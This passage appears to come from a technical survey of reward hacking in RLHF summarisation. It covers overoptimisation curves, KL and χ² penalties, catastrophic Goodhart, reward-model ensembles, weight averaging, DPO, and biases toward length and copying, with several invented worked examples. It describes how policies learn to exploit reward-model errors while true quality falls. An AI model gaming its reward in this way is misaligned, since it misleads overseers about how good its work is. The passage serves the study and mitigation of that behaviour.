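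A second invented SFT model shows how a high correlation between reward and quality can break down as pressure increases. Of its summaries, 49.5% are dull (reward 0, quality 0), 49.5% are good (reward 1, quality 1), and 1% are bad but overrated (reward 3, quality −1). The last column gives this correlation on the policy's own summaries at each pressure.

| Pressure β | Bad summaries | Average reward | Average quality | Correlation |
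|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.93 | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Before training, the correlation is 0.73, well above the correlation of about 0.5 between Böhm and colleagues' learned reward and human ratings. Light pressure helps because it mostly turns dull summaries into good ones. By the time the pressure reaches 2, half the summaries are bad and average quality has fallen below its starting level. This is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

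Under the tilt, the derivative of average quality with respect to β is the covariance of reward and quality on the policy's current summaries. Average quality therefore rises while the two are positively correlated and peaks where the correlation reaches zero, here at a β between 0.5 and 1. This agrees with the OpenAI result that reward and preference were anti-correlated under the heaviest optimisation. Because the policy's summaries change during training, a correlation measured once, on the SFT model's output, is a good guide only to the first small step.

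Skalse and colleagues call a reward model hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. This definition does not involve a starting policy, so the reward model in the table was hackable before training began. They prove that ignoring all policies with low proxy reward does not help. A proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but never reverses its ranking, is guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite. A developer choosing among eight saved checkpoints has a finite set, but their reward model is not guaranteed to be one of these safe proxies.

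Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it treats good behaviour that earns a low proxy reward as seriously as bad behaviour that earns a high one, even though training rarely produces the former. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Similarly, an excellent summary that the reward model underrates is a missed opportunity, whereas training makes overrated summaries more common. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The Laidlaw definition is more useful for summarisation because a developer can check it after a training run by having people compare the policy's summaries with the SFT model's.

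Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in quality:

Δq/σ_q ≥ (1/ρ) [Δf/σ_f − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

Δq and Δf are the changes in average quality and average reward from the SFT model to the policy. χ² is another measure of distance from the SFT model. It is the ratio of each summary's probability under the policy to its probability under the SFT model, averaged over the policy's output, minus 1. In the example, the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.12 standard deviations at a pressure of 0.5, but none at a pressure of 2.

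The bound requires only that the policy write nothing the SFT model would have zero probability of writing, and language models meet this condition. Estimating ρ is harder, because a developer has to use labelled SFT summaries, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of the bad 1%. Reward and quality would match perfectly in such a sample, so the estimate of ρ would be 1 and the bound would wrongly imply that every gain in reward was a gain in quality.

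### When a KL penalty protects

A KL penalty can also miss changes that greatly increase the χ² term. At a pressure of 2 in the last example, bad summaries are 49 times as common as before. This brings χ² to about 24, but the KL divergence is only 1.7 nats, because it averages the logarithms of the probability ratios. In the earlier example, with sound and bad summaries only, a policy that wrote nothing but bad ones would be 4.6 nats from the SFT model. The final OpenAI policy, which labellers liked, was 14 nats away. Wahi concludes more generally that policies can't be ranked by their exposure to hacking from their distance to the starting model alone. A policy can exploit a reward-model error after moving only a short distance, and it can move much further toward summaries that the reward model scores accurately.

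Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ² instead. In their language-model experiment, which was not about summarisation, a larger reward model stood in for true quality and a smaller one supplied the reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. Using a well-chosen penalty mattered much more here than whether it was KL or χ².

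Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when a KL penalty is enough. They write the reward as quality plus error, f = q + e. If quality and error are independent and neither produces extreme values too often, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit. This is because the tilt factor e^(βf) splits into e^(βq) and e^(βe). Under independence, e^(βe) makes large errors more common without changing how good the summaries are, so quality rises exactly as it would under a perfect reward.

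The protection fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, that is, if the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy could write as the SFT model does 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise pick from the summaries with rewards above 1,000. Its average reward would rise by about 1.5 points at a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. With a higher threshold, the policy could get the same gain at an even smaller divergence. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e^(−t), the same strategy gains 1 point at a divergence of 0.99 nats, and raising the threshold doesn't reduce the divergence needed for that gain.

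Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The effect on readers would be milder than the name suggests, because nearly all the summaries are what the SFT model would have written, so average quality stays about the same. The reward is meaningless and the training is wasted, but this is not reward hacking in the sense used here unless quality also falls.

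Heavy tails are probably not the main problem in summarisation. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave rewards close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. Its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have been more than 13 nats from the chat model and gained less than 0.03 points. Neither reward model was made for summaries, so this is indirect evidence. There are only finitely many summaries of at most 48 tokens, so their reward has a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, although a few very large scores could have much the same effect.

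Summarisation violates the independence assumption. In the OpenAI experiment, the same template of pleading and swearing made the summaries bad and led the reward model to overrate them. Copied text and near-empty summaries are likewise both bad and overrated. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why overoptimisation occurs with light-tailed reward models, and they expect real reward models to violate their assumption.

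The guarantee does not hold under weaker assumptions. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but individual errors are large for middling outputs and absent for very good and very bad ones. Strong optimisation then selects middling outputs whose errors raise their scores, and average quality ends up no better than at the start. A summarisation reward model could have errors like these if its labellers agreed about excellent and terrible summaries and guessed about the rest.

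### What averaging several reward models removes

If one reward model has errors that another lacks, their average should be safer to optimise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this for a policy trained on the average of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. The expected gap in true quality between this policy and one trained on r̄, the average of all the reward models that the process could produce, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, the policy therefore approaches the best one possible at the same optimisation pressure, but any bias in r̄ remains however many models are averaged.

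Suppose five reward models each overrate a different 1% of the SFT model's summaries by 2 points. Their average overrates each of the five kinds by only 0.4 points. At a pressure of 3, training against the average raises the share of overrated summaries from 5% to 15% of the output, whereas training against any one of the models would raise the kind it overrates from 1% to 80%. At a pressure of 15, the share under the average reaches 95%, so averaging delays the problem as pressure rises but does not prevent it. If all five models overrate the same 1%, the average still overrates it by 2 points, and the share at a pressure of 3 is again 80%.

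The theorem assumes bounded rewards, independent draws and a policy that reaches the exact tilt. Summarisation meets the first assumption, and reward models that differ only in their random seeds meet the second. The third is doubtful for PPO, as the TL;DR experiment in the same paper shows. The 1/√n rate is also a weak guarantee in practice, because it is multiplied by a constant that can be as large as βe^(2βB), where B is the largest absolute score. With a pressure of β = 3 and scores between −2 and 2, the constant can reach about 490,000. Small ensembles may work much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

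Summarisation does not meet the condition that r̄ equals the true reward. Reward models for one project usually start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same labels, so models trained with different seeds still share the faults of both. Eisenstein and colleagues report that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not end reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors. Averaging a thousand reward models trained on the 2019 labels would remove their random disagreements but not their preference for copied sentences.

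## Experiments in which a second model stands in for the human reader

From 2022, several teams used a second model as the judge because they needed to evaluate far more policies than they could pay people to judge. They needed this many to find out how the peak in judged quality moves with the size of the reward model, or whether several reward models are safer than one.

In the purest version of this design, a large "gold" reward model replaces the human labellers. It picks the better of two outputs many thousands of times, and the researchers train smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices. They then optimise policies against a proxy and score the outputs with the gold model. Quality is the gold score by definition, so any gap between the two scores means that the proxy failed to learn what the gold model rewards. With human labels, a gap could also arise because the labels themselves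 are wrong, like those of 2019 that favoured copied sentences.

Other teams train their reward models on human labels and use the second model only as a judge. The reward models then learn the faults in real labels, but the judge can now be wrong too.

### Two curves for instruction following

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the gold-model design. Their task was following many kinds of written instructions, not summarisation. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and most of the policies had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred.

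Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R the gain in gold reward over that policy. Two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Here, β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards and is not a penalty weight or an optimisation pressure.

For large n, the highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1. Selecting by the gold score itself would therefore raise that score roughly in proportion to d, which explains the square root.

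If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of the best-of-n curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = 2. The KL divergence there is 4 nats, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

| Samples per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these constants, a developer who draws 22,000 samples ends up with answers no better than the best of 6.

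The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20 nats. The curve declines more gently past its peak than the best-of-n curve does. For any values of the constants, doubling the KL divergence from its value at the peak reduces the gain by 17% under the best-of-n formula and 8% under the reinforcement-learning formula.

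Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with n up to 1,000, then found that it also fit results with n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very light optimisation. As in the OpenAI summarisation project, PPO needed more KL divergence than best-of-n. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this was true both for improving the answers and for making them worse.

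Larger proxies gave better results. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β shrank as the proxy grew, which by the formula makes the gold score peak later and higher. More labels also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

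A KL penalty had no measurable benefit over stopping early. It raised the proxy reward a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy scores cannot explain the decline, because such noise makes the gain smaller than the proxy scores predict but never turns it into a loss, as in the light-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues analyse.

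Gao and colleagues also estimate how much it helps to retrain the proxy on fresh labels during training. If the constants stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward. With k = 4, this would more than double the gain at the original peak. The calculation assumes the labeller's choices are correct, so it does not apply to biased labels like those of 2019.

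### Combining several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the gold-model design to test ensembles, again on instruction following. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same labels with different random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

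They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Some invented scores show how these differ:

| Answer | Scores from five proxies | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bad, overrated by one proxy | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

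The mean puts the second answer above the sound one, and the two cautious rules do not. No rule helps with the third answer.

Coste and colleagues found no overoptimisation with best-of-n under either cautious rule, even at 12,500 samples per prompt. Using the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat single proxies, by up to about 30% in final gold reward with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, which reduced gold reward considerably.

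Sampling and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, 12.5 million in total, took about 700 GPU hours. This was expensive, but less so than human labelling.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the rise and fall of the gold reward with OPT models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Its ensemble is a single reward model with three output layers. This design also reduced overoptimisation and needed less compute than earlier ensembles.

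Eisenstein and colleagues obtained a less hopeful result with human labels, and two of their three tasks were summarisation. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out TL;DR comparisons, the 25 reward models of the largest size agreed with the labellers 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

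Despite these near-identical scores, the reward models often disagreed about which summary was best. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest reward models chose the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same pretrained model, but only 26% of the time if they came from different ones. Each reward model also overrated the summaries it chose. On average, it scored its choice from the 64 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The difference was 1.96 points when other reward models from the same pretrained model did the scoring, and 1.68 points when those from different pretrained models did. Some of the errors therefore come from pretraining, and fine-tuning again with a new seed does not remove them.

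The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, the team sampled five summaries of each validation post from the current policy and had pairs of reward models rank them. The correlation between the two models' rankings fell, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretrained models.

The team then built two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. Members of a finetune ensemble share a pretrained model, while members of a pretrain ensemble each have their own. Each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores. The next table gives the share of posts for which the best of 64 summaries beat the SFT model's summary. The judge was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons.

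| Parameters per reward model | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Pretrain ensembles performed best at every size. But a single reward model with 3 billion parameters did as well as an ensemble of five with 770 million each, so splitting about 3 or 4 billion parameters among several models gave no advantage in this experiment. The cautious rules that worked for Coste and colleagues did little or no better than averaging the scores.

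Taking the lowest score also requires the reward models' scores to be comparable, but the Bradley–Terry loss leaves each model's zero point undetermined. One member of the ensemble could therefore score lowest on every summary of a post just because all its scores are shifted down. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

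PPO moved the policies much further than best-of-n did. The team trained a policy to rough convergence at each of five penalty weights and recorded the average reward from T5-XXL:

| KL penalty weight | Single, 220 million | Pretrain ensemble, 220 million | Single, 3 billion | Pretrain ensemble, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
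| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.73 | 2.37 |

With the small reward models, weakening the penalty first improved the summaries and then made them worse. With the ensemble, quality peaked at a weaker penalty and declined less afterwards, but it still declined. With the large reward models, quality did not decline, according to this judge.

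### How much the result depends on the judge

T5-XXL was trained on the same labels as the reward models it was used to evaluate, so Eisenstein and colleagues also prompted PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on those labels, to choose between a policy's summary and the SFT model's. They presented each pair in both orders, drew eight answers per order and took the majority. Because this was expensive, they did it only for policies trained with the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

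The second judge revealed more reward hacking. Its win rates fell as the KL divergence grew, although the average rewards from T5-XXL had kept rising as the penalty weakened. A few very high scores can raise an average without adding wins, but the most likely explanation is the team's, that an evaluator trained on the same preference data overestimates quality.

This bias can hide a fall in quality from a judge with the same training data, so the evidence is strong when such a judge still finds one. A judge with separate training data is less prone to this bias but makes errors of its own, and PaLM-2 may have marked down something that readers would not mind. No human readers took part, so the experiment cannot show where their preference would have peaked.

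Comparisons between methods were more robust. Both judges rated summaries from ensembles above those from single reward models, and both ranked pretrain ensembles first for best-of-64 on TL;DR.

The choice of judge also helps explain why Coste and colleagues were more hopeful. Their gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so if it overrated long answers, an ensemble that did the same would not be marked wrong. Their label noise was also easier to deal with than real human error, because random flips favour no particular kind of answer and so don't teach the proxies a systematic bias. The human labels for TL;DR slightly favoured longer summaries and copied text, and training against any of the reward models, or all of them together, greatly amplified both tendencies.

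The two studies also used different tasks, models and training procedures, so comparing them doesn't isolate one cause. For summarisation, the result with human labels is the better guide.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

An ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every summary. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) tried an alternative on TL;DR. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, varying settings such as the data order and learning rate, and then averaged their weights. This produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than one member of an ensemble. The method depends on the shared pretraining, which keeps the networks similar enough to average.

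The labels came from PaLM-L, a large language model prompted to pick the better of two summaries. A separate reward model, larger than those used in training, scored the policies as a control. This control reward first rose and then collapsed during reinforcement learning. Averaging more reward models, up to six, delayed the collapse and raised the peak. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak any higher.

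PaLM-L also compared the finished policies. After 3,500 training steps, the policy trained on six averaged reward models beat the SFT model 99.8% of the time and beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best individual reward model 79.4% of the time. With best-of-n, summaries chosen by the averaged model beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time.

These figures show that weight averaging helped the policy do better in PaLM-L's evaluations, but they are hard to translate into readers' preferences because PaLM-L had also generated the training labels. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is also limited, because the ensembles had only two members to limit computation. Weight averaging still did better when it also used two.

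Ramé and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified two-layer network, in which each fine-tuning run learns to use a certain feature of the text with probability p. The feature's contribution is proportional to p when many models' scores are averaged, but to p² when their weights are averaged. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore drops only from 0.9 to 0.81, while one that 20% learn drops from 0.2 to 0.04. Weight averaging thus suppresses what only a few runs learn, such as memorised label errors. In a test with 25% of the labels swapped, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did.

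The same formula shows that averaging does not reduce a bias shared by every run. If every run learns to reward length, p is 1, and so is p². The team notes that if all its reward models relied mainly on length, the averaged model would probably do so too.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

A developer can also skip the reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, examined methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best known is DPO, direct preference optimisation. It starts from the exponential tilt, by which an ideal policy trained on a reward r with penalty weight β is proportional to π_SFT e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] plus a constant for each post. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant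 cancels:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_SFT(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_SFT(y⁻|x)])

Minimising the loss makes preferred summaries more probable relative to rejected ones. The policy acts as its own reward model, so there is no separate proxy reward to monitor.

The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO and two variants with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and loss function. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

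All three methods overoptimised, with win rates rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the policies were usually at their best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest, so the decline did not come from repeating the same examples. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. The largest model was less prone to overoptimisation, and its win rate showed little or no decline with IPO.

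The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but are not enough to determine its exact form.

Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between a checkpoint's win rate and how accurately its implied reward predicted the labelled preferences. Choosing a checkpoint by that accuracy would therefore not have worked in their experiments.

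They trace the problem to the loss, which doesn't constrain the probability of summaries that labellers never compared. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write summaries A, B and C of a post. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. The loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally probable, so a policy that writes each of them half the time has the same loss as one that writes each 0.5% of the time and C the other 99%, however bad C is. Reinforcement learning would at least score C with the reward model, but these methods train on a fixed set of pairs and never score the policy's own new summaries.

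### Repetitions since 2025

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the full TL;DR curve with a current model. Newer TL;DR experiments often still use older models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, describes a run with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a Pythia reward model of the same size, and GPT-4 as the judge.

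*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also studies direct preference training on TL;DR, with a "golden" reward model as the judge. The method reweights the training examples and clips the weights at a limit. A moderate limit gave the highest win rate over the dataset's preferred summaries, about 92%, and also the highest KL divergence from the starting model. This is more evidence that distance from the starting model does not by itself measure overoptimisation.

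An experiment can also build a known error into the proxy reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the scores from a reward model trained for summarisation as the true quality of candidate summaries. The proxy uses the same scores but reverses the order of the top-scoring candidates. Best-of-n is especially vulnerable to this error because it always picks the candidate with the highest proxy score. Such experiments can compare selection methods under a known error, but they don't measure how often real reward models have it.

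*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the 2022 study. Its prompts again did not involve summaries; they came from a public chat site and covered code, mathematics and other topics. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies, from the Qwen3 family, had 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of labelled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found the highest gold reward each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 samples per prompt.

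This peak grew very slowly, roughly in proportion to √(log M). Increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), while a straight line in M fitted badly (0.571). The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain, in a simplified setting where gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

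gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, because the labels contain no more useful information. The KL divergence worth allowing therefore grows with log M, where M is the number of labels, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more nats. The rule is a reason to expect diminishing returns from labels, but it cannot be used to calculate a safe stopping point for a summariser. Summaries of one post share many features, so their rewards are not independent, and nobody has tested the rule with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

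The same rise and fall in gold score keeps appearing with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a gold score on medical questions peaked around step 240 and then declined while the rubric reward kept rising.

One recent experiment does connect current scoring models with human ratings of summaries. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses 1,600 summaries from SummEval, a dataset with human ratings for several aspects of quality. An open reward model with 8 billion parameters and an open LLM judge with 32 billion scored all the summaries, and the experiment tested how well one can predict the improvement in human ratings as selection by these scores gets slightly stronger. Adding a second-order term, which lets the predicted curve bend, cut the average error at the end of the curve by 27.1% for the reward model and 24.5% for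 the LLM judge. So even under light optimisation, a straight-line forecast from the first gains misses part of the change in human ratings. The scoring models may have seen SummEval in training. The method also covers only small steps away from the original summaries, not the heavy optimisation under which the 2020 policies collapsed.

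## Length, copying and omission: tests of the reward model and measurements of its summaries

A falling win rate shows that summaries got worse, but not how. To find out, researchers either test the reward model on pairs of summaries that differ in one known way, or track simple features of the policy's summaries, such as length, during training. These methods show that reward models trained on people's preferences tend to make summaries longer, while a reward for factual accuracy alone tends to make them shorter and vaguer.

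### Testing the reward model with edited summaries

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labellers, who did not know which version was edited, then chose between the two, and reward models scored both. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as people chose it (84.1%). But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people chose it 76.4% of the time.

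The paper's appendix breaks the results down further, with slightly different figures:

| Effect of the edit | 1.3-billion reward model prefers it | 6.7-billion reward model prefers it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Longer summary | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

By either set of figures, the larger reward model undervalues edits that improve a summary by shortening it, by 10 to 14 percentage points. This is hard to see in the overall result because, judging by the averages, only about a quarter of the edits shortened a summary. Always picking the longer version would have selected the improved one about 76% of the time.

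The high figures for lengthening edits are also hard to interpret, because every edit in the set was meant as an improvement. A reward model that recognises a useful added fact and one that simply likes length would both choose the longer version. Telling them apart takes harmful edits as well. The post about the forbidden puppy can supply all four kinds:

| Edit | Better version | Choice of a reward model that only likes length |
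|---|---|---|
| Cut "I do not know what to do" from the padded summary | Shorter | Wrong |
| Cut Friday's inspection from the sound summary | Longer | Right |
| Add the plan to hide the dog to a summary that lacks it | Longer | Right |
| Add "Any advice would be greatly appreciated" to the sound summary | Shorter | Wrong |

To build such a test set, an editor makes all four kinds of edit to a sample of summaries. Readers who don't know which version is the original confirm which is better, and the developer drops the pairs they disagree about. The developer reports the reward model's accuracy for each kind of edit. With 200 pairs of each kind, the standard error is about 3.5 points, small enough to detect a gap like the one above. Some of the summaries should come from the trained policy, since a reward model that is reliable on the SFT model's summaries can be unreliable on the policy's.

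Stiennon and colleagues also made some pairs using simple rules instead of an editor. The table below shows how often each reward model chose the version meant to be better.

| Better version | Worse version | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
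| Three random sentences in order | Same sentences shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Post's title | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The last test used only posts from r/tifu, a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, so the added question never belonged in the summary. The smaller reward model still gave the version with the question a higher score about two-thirds of the time. The larger one usually gave it a lower score, but it gave the repeated title the higher score 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller one. A larger reward model can therefore reduce one fault and make another worse, so each new reward model needs its own tests.

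The swapped-roles result shows that the reward models responded to more than length. One labeller changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her" in a summary of a post about a crush, which raised the reward by 0.64, equivalent to a predicted preference of 65% for the edited version. The models also tended to score longer summaries higher, and part of this tendency came from the labellers. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, always picking the longer one matched a labeller's choice 56.9% of the time and the larger reward model's choice 60.3% of the time.

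### Measuring the summaries during training

A slight preference for length can have a large effect once a policy trains on it. In the TL;DR experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, the human labels favoured length and copying only slightly. The policy and the reward models each had 770 million parameters. By the end of reinforcement learning, the policy trained on an ensemble of five reward models wrote summaries about twice as long, on average, as at the start, and the longest sequence of characters that each summary shared with its post had also doubled.

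The exponential tilt shows how this can happen. Suppose the SFT model's summaries average 30 tokens with a standard deviation of 6, lengths follow a normal distribution, and the reward model adds 0.05 points per token. The predicted chance that labellers prefer a summary that is 5 tokens longer is then only 56%. At a pressure of β, the average length rises by β × 0.05 × 6², or 1.8β tokens, so a pressure of 20 would more than double it, to 66 tokens. Real training usually stops short of this theoretical maximum, but Eisenstein and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.01, which corresponds to a pressure of 100. Their summaries could also run to 128 tokens, compared with a limit of 48 in the OpenAI project.

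Comparing preferred and rejected examples in the training data does not always reveal which features a model will overuse after training. In a chat task from the same study, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, roughly half of the answers were lists for the ensemble and for three of its five members.

The copying result is weaker than it looks, because a longer summary can share a longer sequence with the post without copying a larger proportion of its text. Stiennon and colleagues measured overlap as a share of the summary's word pairs, and found that their larger policy copied slightly less than the SFT model (46.0% against 48.9%), while their smaller one copied slightly more (53.3% against 49.0%). Training on preferences therefore does not always increase copying.

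A doubling in length also doesn't prove that the summaries got worse. Eisenstein and colleagues had no human ratings of them. The T5-XXL judge gave the ensemble-trained policy a higher average score at this weakest penalty (2.04) than at a penalty weight of 0.03 (1.85), but the judge was trained on the same labels as the reward models and may also have rewarded length.

On XSum, where the reward was an entailment score, which measures whether the article supports the summary, the summaries instead quickly got shorter and contained fewer numbers. This happened with every reward model, so averaging them did not prevent it. A policy can raise this reward by leaving out details, even if most of them are true. For example, if each detail independently has a 90% chance of being correct, a summary with five details is entirely correct 59% of the time, and one with two details 81% of the time.

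### When readers liked the shorter summaries

Shorter summaries can also be better ones. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on XSum with an entailment reward. The reward was the log-probability that an entailment classifier, also with 11 billion parameters, assigned to the article supporting the summary. A weight α balanced this against a KL term:

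(1 − α) × entailment reward − α × log-ratio to the SFT model

Three raters per summary then answered yes-or-no questions about summaries of 100 test articles. They judged whether the article supported everything in the summary (attribution), whether the summary captured a main idea (salience), and whether it contained only necessary details (conciseness).

| Model | Length in tokens | Entailed, by the classifier | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
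|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21.7 | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 20.1 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 17.7 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

The model with the weaker penalty wrote the shortest summaries, and raters scored it highest on all three questions. The classifier gave much higher scores than the raters did, but the gains from the SFT model to this model were similar: about 31 points on the classifier and 29 on the raters' attribution scores. The reward therefore overstated the summaries' accuracy but not their improvement.

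Eisenstein and colleagues treat shorter, less specific summaries as a symptom of reward hacking. Roit and colleagues also found that weaker regularisation gave shorter summaries with fewer details. The two studies differ in how far training went, where it started and how they measured the result.

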